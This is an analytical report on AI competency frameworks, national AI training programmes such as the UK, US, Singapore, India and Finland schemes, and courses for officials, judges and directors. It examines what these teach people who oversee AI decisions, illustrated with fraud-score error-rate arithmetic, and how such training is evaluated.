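The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Skills for Business Competency Framework* (2023), a consultation draft from the UK's national institute for data science and AI, sorts people into four "personas". The benefits officer is an AI worker, someone whose main job is outside data and AI. She should know the limits of the tools she uses and the risks of AI in her own job. The other personas include AI professionals, who build and maintain systems, and AI citizens, who are members of the public.

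Her manager and the board member would count as AI leaders, who hold senior responsibility for governing new technology. The draft expects leaders to manage suppliers, ensure legal compliance and reduce AI risks across the organisation. They should be experts in data privacy, defining problems and evaluation, and have at least a "working" level in data engineering and modelling, meaning they can apply these skills with some support.

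Read literally, this is far more than leaders need. The modelling skills include programming and choosing between types of neural network, which few board members will ever do. The institute describes the match between personas and skills as indicative, so it probably did not intend every leader to have every skill. The excess may be there because the institute made the draft by mapping existing frameworks and job standards, including apprenticeship standards for data analysts and data scientists.

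The institute consulted the public between November 2023 and January 2024, took advice from an expert group, and then published a second version, the *AI Skills for Business Competency Framework* (2024). The third and current version, the *AI Skills for Business Competency Framework* (2026), followed a year of work with businesses, educators and policymakers. It starts from the duties people perform and sets out the competencies each duty requires, which should suit non-technical jobs better. According to Innovate UK's *AI Skills for Business Competency Framework & Resources*, the framework also informed a £7.5 million government scheme that paid half the cost of AI training for smaller firms. The scheme's use of the framework is evidence that officials have confidence in it, but doesn't show that it improves decisions.

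The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a longer list for public managers. Medaglia, Mikalef and Tangi (2024), in *Competences and governance practices for artificial intelligence in the public sector*, identified 56 competences: 25 technical, 16 managerial, and 15 concerning policy, law and ethics. Some are close to governance judgement, such as deciding whether to delegate a task to AI, auditing, and buying AI systems. Others, such as programming and training algorithms, are work for specialists.

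The list comes from 48 documents, an online workshop with 40 experts, and 19 interviews in seven public organisations. Most of the interviewees had already attended the workshop, so the workshop and interviews were not independent sources. The interviewees were mostly data analysts, project managers and heads of technology. None had the job title of caseworker, so the list is probably a better guide to what people need to run an AI project than to what they need to decide a claim.

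One of the 56 competences is a "positive attitude towards AI". This may help someone introducing a system, but it is a strange requirement for an overseer, who has to be willing to conclude that the system is wrong.

The Broadband Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Transformation Competencies for Civil Servants* (2022) covers planning digital services, using and governing data, and managing digital projects. It adds five attitudes: trust, creativity, adaptability, curiosity and experimentation. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and the head of Nokia, the telecommunications company, co-chaired the working group behind the framework. The group reviewed literature, interviewed experts and held consultations, with separate ones for Africa and Latin America.

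The framework is built around the question of what officials need to "design and implement digital and AI transformation initiatives". That question presupposes that the government has already decided to use the technology, although the framework does include privacy, law and ethics.

In its guidance on AI assurance, SFIA, an international skills framework for digital jobs, divides responsibility among people who build or run systems, people who govern their risks, people who help staff adapt to them, and independent auditors. Those who govern should be able to interpret logs and model documentation but should not be responsible for the engineering, and auditors should not design the controls they audit. SFIA also distinguishes the skills people need for their own responsibilities from the literacy they need to work with others, so a governance lead needs technical literacy but not an engineer's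 skills.

This distinction is more useful to a non-technical manager than a long list of technical subjects. But SFIA's guidance describes assurance specialists, and the benefits officer fits none of its four roles. The guidance also cites no study to support the division.

Little of the guidance is written specifically for board members. The Turing Institute groups them with other leaders, and SFIA gives a board-level role the task of deciding how much AI risk the organisation will accept. Universities and training companies also advise executives. LSE's *AI Leadership Skills Executives Should Have in 2026* lists the dangers of neglecting these skills, including stalled pilots, overspending, lost competitive momentum and lower trust among employees. These are all losses to the organisation, but a board that answers for a fraud score also needs to consider the people whose payments the score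 delays.

None of the methods used to develop these frameworks tested whether people with the listed competences make better decisions than people without them. The Broadband Commission's working group recommended that governments start testing its framework through training programmes. Until someone does that, the lists are informed opinion about what the job requires. They are still useful, particularly where groups with different purposes agree.

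### The competencies as observable acts

A manager can see whether an officer paid a claimant despite a high score and wrote down a good reason, but not whether the officer "understands the limitations of AI". appliedAI Institute's *AI Skills Framework* similarly argues that existing frameworks raise awareness but rarely describe the skills particular jobs require. The institute is promoting its own alternative, but the Turing draft and the Joint Research Centre's list bear out much of the criticism.

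The table turns the frameworks' common ground into acts that someone could observe, and names the closest support for each.

| Role | Act | What an observer would see | Closest support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | Departs from advice and records why | She pays the refuge resident and notes that the letter explains the moves and the new account | The Alan Turing Institute: documenting risk decisions |
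| Officer | Explains a decision to the person affected | She tells a claimant why a payment is on hold, what evidence would release it and how to challenge it | The Alan Turing Institute: helping people understand and challenge outcomes |
| Officer | Escalates a problem | She sends her manager the three refuge files with a note on what they share | SFIA: knowing the thresholds for escalation |
| Manager | Questions a supplier | She asks how the system performed on claims like the agency's, and delays the purchase until she gets an answer | Medaglia and colleagues: knowing how to buy AI |
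| Manager | Reads error rates | She works out how many flagged claimants are honest | SFIA: interpreting model documentation |
| Manager | Suspends a system | She stops the scoring of refuge residents' claims until someone has found the fault | The Alan Turing Institute: enforcing processes that keep systems safe |
| Board member | Judges whether a system suits the decision | He refuses to approve a score for decisions that depend on facts the system cannot see | Medaglia and colleagues: choosing whether to delegate to AI |

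The roles overlap. The manager also has to judge whether a system suits a decision before proposing it, and the board can order her to suspend a system. In a small council, one person might do everything in the table except approve her own proposals.

The frameworks agree most clearly on the need for skills in choosing and buying AI systems. The Turing Institute covers supplier management, Medaglia and colleagues include procurement, and the Broadband Commission's working group advises governments to assess the risk of becoming dependent on one vendor. The frameworks also broadly agree that staff should know when AI is unsuitable. In *AI skills at work*, an article for the UK government body Skills England, Slater (2026) includes this in effective training for employees generally.

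The frameworks provide weaker support for acts that oppose the system. The Turing draft covers documenting decisions about risk at each stage of a system's life, which is very different from an officer explaining why she overrode one recommendation. SFIA mentions escalation but does not describe how a caseworker would do it. Neither the Turing draft nor SFIA's guidance lists suspending a system as a competency, although the AI Act will sometimes require deployers to do so.

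Public bodies sometimes have to stop using an AI system. One of Medaglia and colleagues' own case studies is Gladsaxe, a Danish municipality that began experimenting in 2017 with an algorithm to identify children at risk of abuse. It discontinued the project in 2019 after strong criticism over privacy, transparency and bias. Someone there needed the authority to end the project, and enthusiasm for AI would not have helped them decide.

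The acts also depend on one another. If officers record that they overrode the system but not why, the manager cannot see that refuge letters explain a group of overrides. The officers' reasons are useful only in the individual cases unless the manager reads the records.

### How much statistics an overseer needs

Reading error rates sounds like the most technical task in the table. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its system flags 90% of the fraudulent claims (its detection rate) and 5% of the honest ones (its false-alarm rate). A manager who hears "90%" might assume that a flagged claimant is probably guilty. She can check this by counting how many of the flagged claims are fraudulent and how many are honest.

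| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged claims, about 15%, are fraudulent. The other 495 are honest, because fraud is so rare that a small percentage of the honest claims outnumbers a large percentage of the fraudulent ones.

If *p* is the share of claims that are fraudulent, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Here that is 0.009 / 0.0585. The manager does not need the formula if she can fill in the table.

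A flagged claim is still about fifteen times as likely to be fraudulent as a claim picked at random, so it makes sense for officers to look at flagged claims first. But an officer should expect to clear about eleven of every thirteen flagged files. If she upholds most of the flags, she may be deferring to the system, or fraud may be more common than the agency thought.

The table also shows why the manager needs to ask the supplier what share of its test claims were fraudulent. If the supplier had tested the system on 10,000 claims, half of them fraudulent, it would have flagged 4,500 fraudulent claims and 250 honest ones. The supplier could truthfully say that about 95% of flags were correct, but the figure for the same software at the agency would be 15%.

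She should also ask for the figures by group. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 claimants have recently moved, and 10 of them are committing fraud, the same 1% share as among everyone else. The system catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 198 of the 990 honest movers, or 20%, so only about 4% of its flags in this group are correct. The overall false-alarm rate could still be 5% if the rate for everyone else were about 3.3%. The manager could see this in a table with one extra row for recent movers.

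The manager can also change the threshold. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the detection rate to 70% and the false-alarm rate to 1%. The system now flags 169 claims, of which 70 are fraudulent. It misses 20 more frauds than before but wrongly flags 396 fewer honest people. Whether this is better depends partly on what happens after a flag, which could be a request for one more payslip or a month without money.

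So far, none of this requires programming or knowledge of how the model works. It takes multiplication and the habit of asking what a percentage is a percentage of. But a computer vision specialist in Amsterdam told Medaglia and colleagues that public-sector staff working with AI must be able to "look into the motor of the car" to understand bias. A table broken down by group can show that the system treats movers badly, but someone with technical skills will probably have to find the cause and fix it. The manager can suspend the scoring in the meantime.

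Checking whether the rates are accurate is harder. To know the detection rate, the agency has to know how many frauds the system missed, and nobody normally investigates unflagged claims. Checking a random sample would help, but with 10 frauds among 9,415 unflagged claims, a sample of 500 would contain about 0.5 frauds on average. Most samples of that size would contain none, and a manager could wrongly conclude that the system misses nothing. She needs enough training to realise that she needs a statistician for this.

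## What national skilling programmes and governance courses teach

Governments are training millions of people to use AI. Most of the courses are short and open to everyone, and they teach people to write instructions for a chatbot and check its answers. Far fewer courses are for the officials, judges and company directors who have to answer for AI systems. A syllabus shows what a course offers, which may be very different from what people learn. But people are unlikely to learn a skill, such as questioning a supplier, from a course that leaves it off the syllabus.

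### Courses for everyone

The United Kingdom's AI Skills Boost aims to train 10 million workers by 2030, up from an original target of 7.5 million, according to the government's *AI Skills Boost explainer* (2026). The government's January 2026 press release, *Free AI training for all*, describes courses in drafting text, creating content and completing administrative tasks. Ministers want the UK to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, and research published the same day as the press release found that only 21% of UK workers felt confident using AI at work.

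Technology companies including Google, IBM and Microsoft developed the courses. Skills England then assessed them against a new benchmark, as its chair Smith (2026) explains in *AI Skills Boost*. Skills England's *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026) has six skills:

- writing clear instructions for AI tools
- using AI tools for routine work
- using simple software to automate tasks
- adjusting a tool's settings to get better results
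- understanding the risks and consequences of using AI
- analysing information with AI, which includes checking outputs and spotting errors

Under the fifth skill, Skills England says that understanding the risks helps people decide when to rely on AI and when to use their own judgement. This sentence is the closest the benchmark comes to covering governance judgement.

A worker who completes a course covering all six skills receives a virtual badge. The courses last between 20 minutes and nine hours, according to Newswav's *How to sign up for the UK government's free AI courses scheme*. If the shortest course divides its time equally among the six skills, it spends a little over three minutes on risks.

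People earn the badge by completing a course, and the benchmark includes no test of its own. Yet Skills England tells employers that badges will help them know who can use simple AI tools safely. Pearson (2026), an education and testing company, joined the programme in June. It describes its job as helping to move from participation in training to verified readiness for work, which suggests that the badge had not verified much.

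The government reported one million completed courses between June 2025 and January 2026. Someone who completed three courses would count three times. The total also includes courses completed by the partner companies' own employees, as Patel (2026) reported in *AI Skills Hub risks 'copy and paste of past failure'*, and the department would not break the figure down, citing commercial sensitivity. PwC UK, which designed the programme's website with Innovate UK, counted just over 2,000 registered learners there in seven months. Both figures could be right if most people took courses on the companies' own sites, but neither shows how many workers the programme has trained.

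Singapore's programme is for civil servants. Its Institute of Digital Government opened on 18 September 2026 and aims to train more than 150,000 of about 158,000 public officers by 2028. According to The Straits Times' *More than 150,000 public officers to receive AI, data training*, every officer must take annual modules in cybersecurity, data protection and AI literacy. There are also three pathways: Aware 101 for beginners, Apply 201 for officers who know the basics of AI, and Build 301 for officers who want to make their own tools. Singapore aims for every officer to reach the Apply level in 2028, according to Zaobao's *数码政府学院正式启动 三基础课程助公务员掌握技能*.

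Officers start with "product thinking", which means working out what users need and what the problem is before considering technology. Jasmin Lau, the minister who launched the institute, told leaders not to treat AI as a performance target in itself. In remarks quoted in Berita Harian's *Lebih 150,000 pegawai awam bakal dilengkapi kemahiran digital, AI jelang 2028* (2026), she said officers should learn how the tools work and then judge whether they are useful. This is closer to governance judgement than the UK benchmark, because it allows officers to conclude that AI won't help. However, a tool that is useful to officers can still treat claimants unfairly. A fraud score might save an officer several hours a week but delay payments to people living in refuges.

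India launched YUVA AI for All in November 2025, also with a target of 10 million people. It is a free course of about four and a half hours on what AI is, how it is changing work and education, and how to use it safely. A separate scheme called SOAR teaches AI to school pupils and their teachers. Canada announced three free courses in September 2026, for schoolteachers, post-secondary students and the general public, as Mountjoy (2026) reported in *Canadians can sign up for the government's free AI basics course*. None is specifically for the federal officials whose training Canada's directive requires.

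Finland's Elements of AI is older and more technical. The University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched it in 2018, hoping to teach 1% of Finns, and more than a million people worldwide have since signed up. It mostly explains how AI works and teaches little about using particular tools.

In one of its exercises, learners work out how likely a woman with a positive breast cancer screening result is to have cancer. Five in 100 women have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy women. The odds before the test are 5 to 95. A positive result is eight times as likely for a woman with cancer as for a healthy one, so the odds become 40 to 95, or a probability of about 30%. A manager who has done this exercise could use the same method to work out how many claimants flagged by a fraud score are honest.

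| Programme | Audience and target | Length | What the learner has to do | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Skills Boost | All adults; 10 million workers by 2030 | 20 minutes to 9 hours for a badge course | Complete a course | Confident and responsible use of simple AI tools |
| Singapore: Institute of Digital Government | Over 150,000 public officers by 2028 | Annual modules, plus a plan for teams of one hour a week for 12 weeks | Complete the compulsory modules | Effective use of AI in public service |
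| US: Make America AI-Ready | American workers | Seven lessons of under 10 minutes | Answer multiple-choice questions | Basic AI skills, and more willingness to use AI |
| India: YUVA AI for All | General public; 10 million people | About 4.5 hours | Complete the course | A first introduction to AI |
| Finland: Elements of AI | General public; originally 1% of Finns | About 50 hours, for two university credits | Solve exercises | Understanding what AI is and what it can do |

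### The American syllabus and the refuge file

The United States has published both a detailed syllabus and a very short course. The syllabus, *The Department of Labor's Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework*, has five content areas with five examples in each. The department issued it in February 2026 as voluntary guidance for colleges, employment services and other trainers, in a notice entitled *The U.S. Department of Labor's Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework* (2026). The framework defines AI literacy as a basic set of competencies for using and evaluating AI responsibly, with a focus on generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. A fraud score comes from a different kind of AI, which makes predictions about people.

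Suppose the benefits officer has learned all 25 examples before she opens the refuge file.

**Understanding AI principles.** She knows that AI systems find statistical patterns, that they can give wrong answers with high confidence, and that people chose their data and goals. This helps her read the high score correctly.

**Explore AI uses.** One of the uses the framework lists, decision-support systems, matches her job. These systems generate recommendations, risk assessments or forecasts to inform human decisions. The framework lists them alongside drafting marketing copy and transcribing audio, and gives no specific advice on reviewing a risk assessment.

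All five examples under "Direct AI effectively" are about writing prompts and giving the system information. She doesn't write a prompt, because the score arrives with the file.

**Evaluate AI outputs.** The framework advises workers to check facts against trusted sources, look for gaps and faulty assumptions, and apply their own expertise. Checking sources would help her correct a chatbot's wrong date for a regulation, but not decide whether the claimant is honest, which is her job. This is still the most useful part of the syllabus for her, because looking for gaps could lead her to the letter, and she knows enough about refuges to understand what it means.

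**Use AI responsibly.** She learns to take more care when the stakes are high, to report misuse and to accept that she remains responsible for her decisions. The framework advises employers to give staff clear guidance on using AI, but it doesn't tell her what to do if her manager allows two minutes for each file, although she would still be responsible for the result.

The department's course, Make America AI-Ready, covers the basics in seven daily text-message lessons. KIOS's *The Labor Department wants to teach you to use AI more* (2026) reports that a digital literacy expert who reviewed it for the broadcaster NPR said that, for such a short course, it explained well why context matters and why AI's answers should be checked. The course first asks learners to rate their confidence in their knowledge of AI on a scale up to 10, but then gives everyone the same lessons, according to Straight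 Arrow's *AI experts and novices took the 'Make America AI-Ready' course*.

Multiple-choice questions can test whether the officer knows she should check an output, but not whether she would read a long file to the end when the answer already seems clear from the score.

The course finishes by asking how often the learner now uses AI tools. It challenges anyone who answers "occasionally" to find a routine task that AI could help with that week. This reply ignores the possibility that some people may use AI only occasionally because they have correctly judged that it doesn't suit most of their work. The head of Arist, the company that delivers the course for free, said that early data showed a large increase in AI use. That fits the programme's aim of promoting adoption, but it doesn't show that people are relying on AI for suitable tasks. The course also links to a video suggesting that people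 could ask a chatbot whether a foraged mushroom is safe to eat.

### Courses for people who answer for AI systems

The UK opened its National School of Government and Public Services in autumn 2026 to train civil servants and public-sector leaders. Its announcements so far are mainly about using and building AI, though the school is an obvious place to teach oversight. The Cabinet Office's *Minister launches new campus for National School of Government* describes training that ranges from ways to cut clerical work to courses in cloud engineering. The school has also made "AI in Action" the theme of this year's One Big Thing, a learning initiative for the whole civil service. The school also promises to evaluate the impact of its courses, which could eventually provide better evidence than completion figures.

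UK managers can also take apprenticeship units on AI leadership and strategy, which the UK government mentions in *New tools will help employers maximise AI productivity gains*. These units last between one and 16 weeks, according to the government's *AI apprenticeship to close digital skills gap holding back millions of workers*, so they can cover much more than a badge course. But a strategy unit could teach managers to plan where to introduce AI without teaching them when to stop using it.

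In Singapore, 150 senior leaders, including the heads of ministries and agencies, have taken basic digital training. More recently they practised building things with AI, such as morning briefings and personal agents, and cabinet members attended similar sessions. *Launch of Institute of Digital Government (Factsheet)* (2026), published by MDDI, the ministry responsible for the institute, also announces courses in data governance and leadership training on the challenges of digital technology. Building an agent may well show a senior official how easily one goes wrong, but it is poor preparation for suspending a system that thousands of staff depend on when the minister wants to know what will happen to the backlog.

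Nigeria's course for senior civil servants explicitly aims to teach oversight. The office of the head of the civil service launched the three-day programme with UNESCO, with support from the European Union, as Olugbode reported in *FG Moves to Entrench AI in Governance*. Participants are expected to return to their ministries able to deploy AI tools and strengthen the oversight of digital systems. They are also expected to train their colleagues, which is a cheap way to reach a large civil service but depends on senior officials finding time to teach and remembering the difficult parts.

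At the opening, the head of the civil service warned of bias, privacy violations and weak accountability, and said that AI purchases must comply with procurement law. She also promoted Service Wise GPT, an AI platform that helps officials navigate rules and regulations. The government therefore wants the same people to adopt AI and to restrain it. That is reasonable to expect of managers, but the balance between the two matters, and the published aims do not show how the three days are divided between them.

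Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, runs a Government AI Campus, and InnovateUS gives free training to public employees in the United States. Both teach officials to use generative AI and manage its risks.

#### A syllabus for judges

UNESCO's online course *AI and the Rule of Law*, launched in 2022 for judges and others who work in courts, is closer to a pure governance syllabus. Its six modules cover:

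1. why digital technology and AI matter for justice systems
2. how those systems are adopting AI
3. online courts
4. algorithmic bias and what it means for judicial decisions
5. human rights
6. the ethics and governance of AI in the courts

None of the modules teaches prompting. Suppose the refuge resident appeals and her case reaches a judge who has taken the course. The second module should help the judge recognise that an AI score may have shaped the decision, even if the agency's letter to her doesn't mention it. The fourth gives the judge a reason to ask whether the model is unfair to people who have recently moved. The fifth is relevant to whether she had a fair chance to challenge a score she may never have seen.

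A judge would still need to understand the agency's answer. If the agency replies that its system is 95% accurate, the judge has to question that figure as carefully as a manager buying the system would. A lesson on bias might cover this, but a judge can learn that algorithms may be biased without learning to calculate an error rate for one group.

American judges already have to decide how much weight to give risk scores in sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, but required written warnings about its limits. According to one of the warnings, some studies have raised questions about whether such scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk. Reading this doesn't settle how much a judge should rely on a particular defendant's score, and a course would have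 to include practice with actual cases to help much.

#### Guidance for directors

The Australian Institute of Company Directors and the Human Technology Institute published *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* for company boards in 2024. It covers who is responsible for AI, how the board supervises it, how to assess its effects on people and how to monitor it. This suits a board's work better than a lesson in prompting, because a director can ask who can switch off a fraud-scoring system without knowing how to write a good prompt. But a board can easily reduce such guidance to a set of policies to approve, and a director might approve them all without asking to see the error rates.

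### What each programme teaches an overseer

The table compares six programmes with the seven acts drawn from the competency frameworks. An act is "taught" if it, or the main skill behind it, has its own topic, module or exercise. It is "mentioned" if a phrase or a broader topic covers part of it, and "absent" if the programme's published description does not cover it.

| Act | UK benchmark | US framework | Singapore institute | Elements of AI | UNESCO course for judges | Nigerian course |
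|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departs from advice and records why | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Absent |
| Explains a decision to the person affected | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Absent |
| Escalates a problem | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Questions a supplier | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned |
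| Reads error rates | Absent | Absent | Absent | Taught | Mentioned | Absent |
| Suspends a system | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Judges whether a system suits the decision | Mentioned | Mentioned | Taught | Mentioned | Taught | Absent |

Some of these marks are generous. The UK benchmark gets both of its marks for the sentence about when to rely on AI. The US framework gets its first mark for advising workers to apply their own judgement, although it does not ask them to record their reasons. It gets its second for covering how to report misuse, and its third for covering how to recognise where human input remains essential. Singapore's institute is marked "taught" for product thinking, which concerns whether technology would help and may not cover whether it would be fair.

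Elements of AI is marked "taught" for the screening exercise and "mentioned" for a chapter on AI's effects on society. The marks for the judges' course are based on its module titles. The bias module accounts for the marks on departing from advice and reading error rates. The human rights module accounts for the mark on explaining decisions, because a fair hearing normally includes reasons. The modules on adoption and governance account for the last mark. Nigeria's only mark is based on the opening speech about procurement law, because "strengthen oversight" is too general to match any particular act.

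Courses with brief public descriptions may cover more than this comparison shows. An instructor in Abuja, for example, may have spent a whole afternoon on suspending systems. The comparison also marks the UK and US programmes on work they didn't set out to teach. They aimed to help people use chatbots and never claimed to train benefits officers to review fraud scores. The marks matter if an employer treats a general course as preparation for oversight.

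Only the most technical course in the table clearly teaches the arithmetic for reading error rates. This suggests that overseers need some technical training as well as governance training. The technical content that helps a manager differs from what most national programmes now teach, and she would get more from an hour on false alarms than from an hour on prompts.

### The case for broad tool training

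The best argument for the national programmes is that they reach people whom governance courses don't. A three-day course for senior officials excludes care workers and small shop owners, who may already be using chatbots. Slater describes how the Good Things Foundation, a British charity, uses plain English, short lessons and community support to teach people who might otherwise miss out on AI. A long course on governance would probably be useless to them.

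Broad courses are also cheap for the learner, and a basic course can prepare people for a harder one. Someone who has watched a chatbot invent a source has a better idea of what "confident but wrong" means than someone who has only heard the phrase. Tool training can also teach judgement. In another of Slater's cases, a company brought in an AI tool for complex regulatory submissions and used real projects to teach staff to interpret and validate its output. These employees knew what a good submission looked like, so they could check the output against that.

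Singapore's pathways lead from Aware to Apply to Build, and the UK programme's courses range from introductory literacy to data science and machine learning engineering. A benefits manager who wants to go further after the introductory course will find plenty of courses that teach technical skills, but far fewer that teach how to question a supplier.

### The case that it displaces oversight skills

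Critics argue that these courses distract from more important skills. Roa Powell of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, said in *Government offers UK adults free AI training for work* that short technical courses were not enough and that workers also needed support to build judgement and critical thinking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing the Colorado Applied AI Workforce Initiative* (2026) also calls for practice in testing outputs and explaining where human judgement is still needed.

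Lauren McFerran, who chairs the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, told NPR that it was misleading to teach workers that the big danger in AI is failing to check facts. She said workers are worried about what their managers do with AI, including setting unrealistic targets. Her objection applies to oversight because a course on checking outputs treats mistakes as the user's problem, even though an unrealistic target can prevent even a well-trained officer from checking anything.

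Some course providers also have a conflict of interest. Technology companies developed the UK's badge courses, and Government Digital and Data's *Artificial intelligence fundamentals*, a list of courses for British civil servants, includes introductory qualifications from Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. These companies know their products well and can teach people to use them, but they have much less reason to teach a manager to delay a purchase until the supplier produces better evidence. Skills England's check doesn't solve this problem, because its benchmark doesn't cover procurement.

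Courses that encourage people to use AI could also make them less careful. Skills England expects its technical skills to make people more confident and therefore more likely to use AI at work. If an officer's confidence grows faster than her ability to tell right advice from wrong, she could accept more wrong advice as well as more right advice. This is plausible, but a syllabus can't show whether it happens.

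The claim that tool training displaces oversight training is weaker if taken literally. It would mean that employers had dropped or decided against oversight training because their staff had taken a general course, and the critics give no example of this. Many organisations may have had no oversight training to displace. DWP is a partner in AI Skills Boost, yet its public record for the Universal Credit model lists no required training. The more likely danger is that a manager will see her officers' badges and assume they are ready to oversee a fraud score.

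The two kinds of training also don't have to compete for time. If 10 million workers each took a 20-minute course, that would take about 3.3 million hours. If one in fifty of them makes or approves AI-assisted decisions, giving those 200,000 people 12 hours of practice each, on cases like the ones they decide, would take 2.4 million hours. The practice material would cost more to write, because each job needs its own cases and someone who knows the right answers.

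## What course evaluations, surveys and literacy tests show

An agency that sends its officers on an AI course can easily count how many finish, but it is harder to find out whether they handle a misleading fraud score any better. Trainers often sort evaluations using a four-level scheme that Donald Kirkpatrick, an American specialist in workplace training, set out in articles from 1959 onwards.

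| Level | What the evaluator asks | What would count for the benefits officer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reaction | Did people like the course and find it useful? | She gives it four out of five |
| 2. Learning | What do they now know, or know how to do? | She can work out how many flagged claimants are honest |
| 3. Behaviour | Do they work differently? | On an ordinary day, she reads the refuge file to the end and pays |
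| 4. Results | Is the organisation doing better? | The agency wrongly holds fewer payments without missing more fraud |

Completing a course isn't one of the levels on the scale. Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next, since an officer can enjoy a course and learn nothing, or learn to calculate error rates and never get time to do it. Level 4 results are the hardest to interpret, since the number of wrongly held payments might fall only because the manager raised the threshold that month.

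Governance judgement belongs mostly at level 3. A classroom exercise can show that an officer can spot a bad recommendation, which is level 2, but not whether she will do so at work with forty files waiting.

### What the programmes have counted

It is hard to find published evidence that the big public programmes, including One Big Thing, InnovateUS and Elements of AI, improve decisions. The UK government's count of AI Skills Boost completions and the sign-up figures for Elements of AI do not even reach level 1. One Big Thing took AI as its theme only this year, so an evaluation may still come.

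There is slightly more evidence for the American text-message course, whose provider described an increase in AI use. That is a change in behaviour, so it belongs at level 3, but it shows adoption of AI rather than competence in governing it.

Universities have published more about their courses, although mostly about students. In *From Understanding to Creation*, Shehu (2026) compares several of these courses before evaluating her own at George Mason University in Virginia. The table lists the university courses alongside the public programmes.

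| Course | Who took it | What the evaluators measured | Compared with | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Skills Boost | Adults in the UK | One million completions | Nothing | None |
| Finland: Elements of AI | General public | Over a million sign-ups | Nothing | None |
| US: Make America AI-Ready | American workers | Use of AI tools | Use before the course | 3, for adoption only |
| University of Texas at Austin: CS 309 | Undergraduates | Interest (4.34 out of 5) and engagement (4.04), from 180 people | Nothing | 1 |
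| New York University: We Are AI | Librarians and professional staff | Self-rated understanding, up from about 4 to 6 out of 10 | Their own earlier ratings | 2, but only as confidence |
| Kong and colleagues' 14-hour course | Senior secondary pupils | Ability to apply AI ideas to real problems | The same pupils beforehand | 2 |
| George Mason University: UNIV 182 | Up to 40 undergraduates per semester | Quality of reasoning in coursework | Their own earlier coursework | 2 |

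Of the four university and school courses, only New York University's is aimed at working professionals. Participants discussed case studies of responsible AI in small groups led by trained facilitators. Their ratings of their own understanding rose by about two points out of ten, but these ratings measure confidence. Someone who has spent several weeks hearing about bias and training data will feel that they understand AI better, whether or not they could find the fault in a fraud score.

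Self-ratings can also hide real learning. An officer might rate her knowledge four out of ten before a course, discover how much she had misunderstood, and give the same rating at the end. Evaluators can partly correct for this by asking her after the course to rate her starting knowledge again.

The average rating of 4.34 from Texas is hard to interpret because Shehu's summary does not include a response rate, and people who enjoyed a course may be more likely to fill in the form about it.

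Shehu's own evaluation goes further because it examines what students produced. Most of the students came from outside science and technology. Over a semester, they trained image classifiers, ran an experiment on how well chatbots reason, and then built something with AI and defended it before outside evaluators. The experiment was meant to teach them that a fluent explanation may not contain valid reasoning, which would be useful for any overseer to have seen firsthand. The instructor coded the students' work at four stages and found that they moved from intuitive description to technically grounded designs with built-in safeguards.

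This is good evidence that people without a technical background can do technical work, but weaker evidence about their judgement. The assignments changed as the course went on, and every checkpoint of the final project required a review of ethics, privacy and security. Students who included safeguards at that stage were following the assignment and might not think of them unprompted. An instructor, who was likely to hope for progress, also coded the students' work. And an undergraduate with a semester to spend on a project is in a very different position from an officer with a few minutes for each file.

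None of these evaluations measured whether people accepted good advice and rejected bad advice at work. An agency could measure this without a research department. Suppose officers currently reject 40% of wrong recommendations and their manager hopes a course will raise this to 60%. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, she would need just under 100 files with planted errors before the course and the same number after it. Twenty officers could each review five of these files each time, although she should add more because one officer's answers tend to be similar. She would also need files where the system was right, to check that the course hadn't just made officers suspicious of every recommendation.

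### Rating yourself and answering questions

Many researchers measure AI literacy with questionnaires that ask people how much they know. One of these, SNAIL (the Scale for the assessment of non-experts' AI literacy), has 31 items in three groups: technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. People rate themselves on each item, and nobody checks whether their ratings are accurate.

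Test questions have right answers. In the earlier fraud example, about 85% of flagged claimants were honest. A manager asked for that figure could rate her understanding of error rates at six out of seven and still answer 5%, the share of honest claimants whom the system flags.

Self-ratings are cheap and can cover a wide range of skills, but they reflect confidence as well as knowledge. People who know little about a subject may not know what they are missing. Psychologists call one version of this the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves most. Some researchers think the effect is partly a statistical artefact, but even if it is, a high score on a self-rated literacy scale can come from an expert or an overconfident beginner.

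A very hard literacy test gives researchers little information. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked people in nine countries two factual questions about AI, and also how familiar they were with it. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both factual questions fully right, so the two questions could hardly separate well-informed laypeople from poorly informed ones.

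Even a perfect test of AI knowledge would not measure judgement. To find out whether people who know more about AI also show better judgement, researchers have to test their knowledge and then observe how they use AI advice.

### Knowing about AI and knowing how well you did

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, open beside each problem and had to consult it at least once before answering. They averaged 13.0 correct answers. A much larger group in an earlier study had averaged 9.5 on the same problems without AI, and ChatGPT on its own averaged 13.7. People with AI did better than people alone and slightly worse than the AI alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues found across many experiments.

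On average, the participants thought they had answered 16.5 questions correctly, well above their actual score. They also guessed that ChatGPT alone would have scored nearly 18, about four more than it did. Much of their overconfidence may therefore have come from overestimating the system. In their own accounts, 59% described using it in ways that the researchers classed as heavy trust, such as pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

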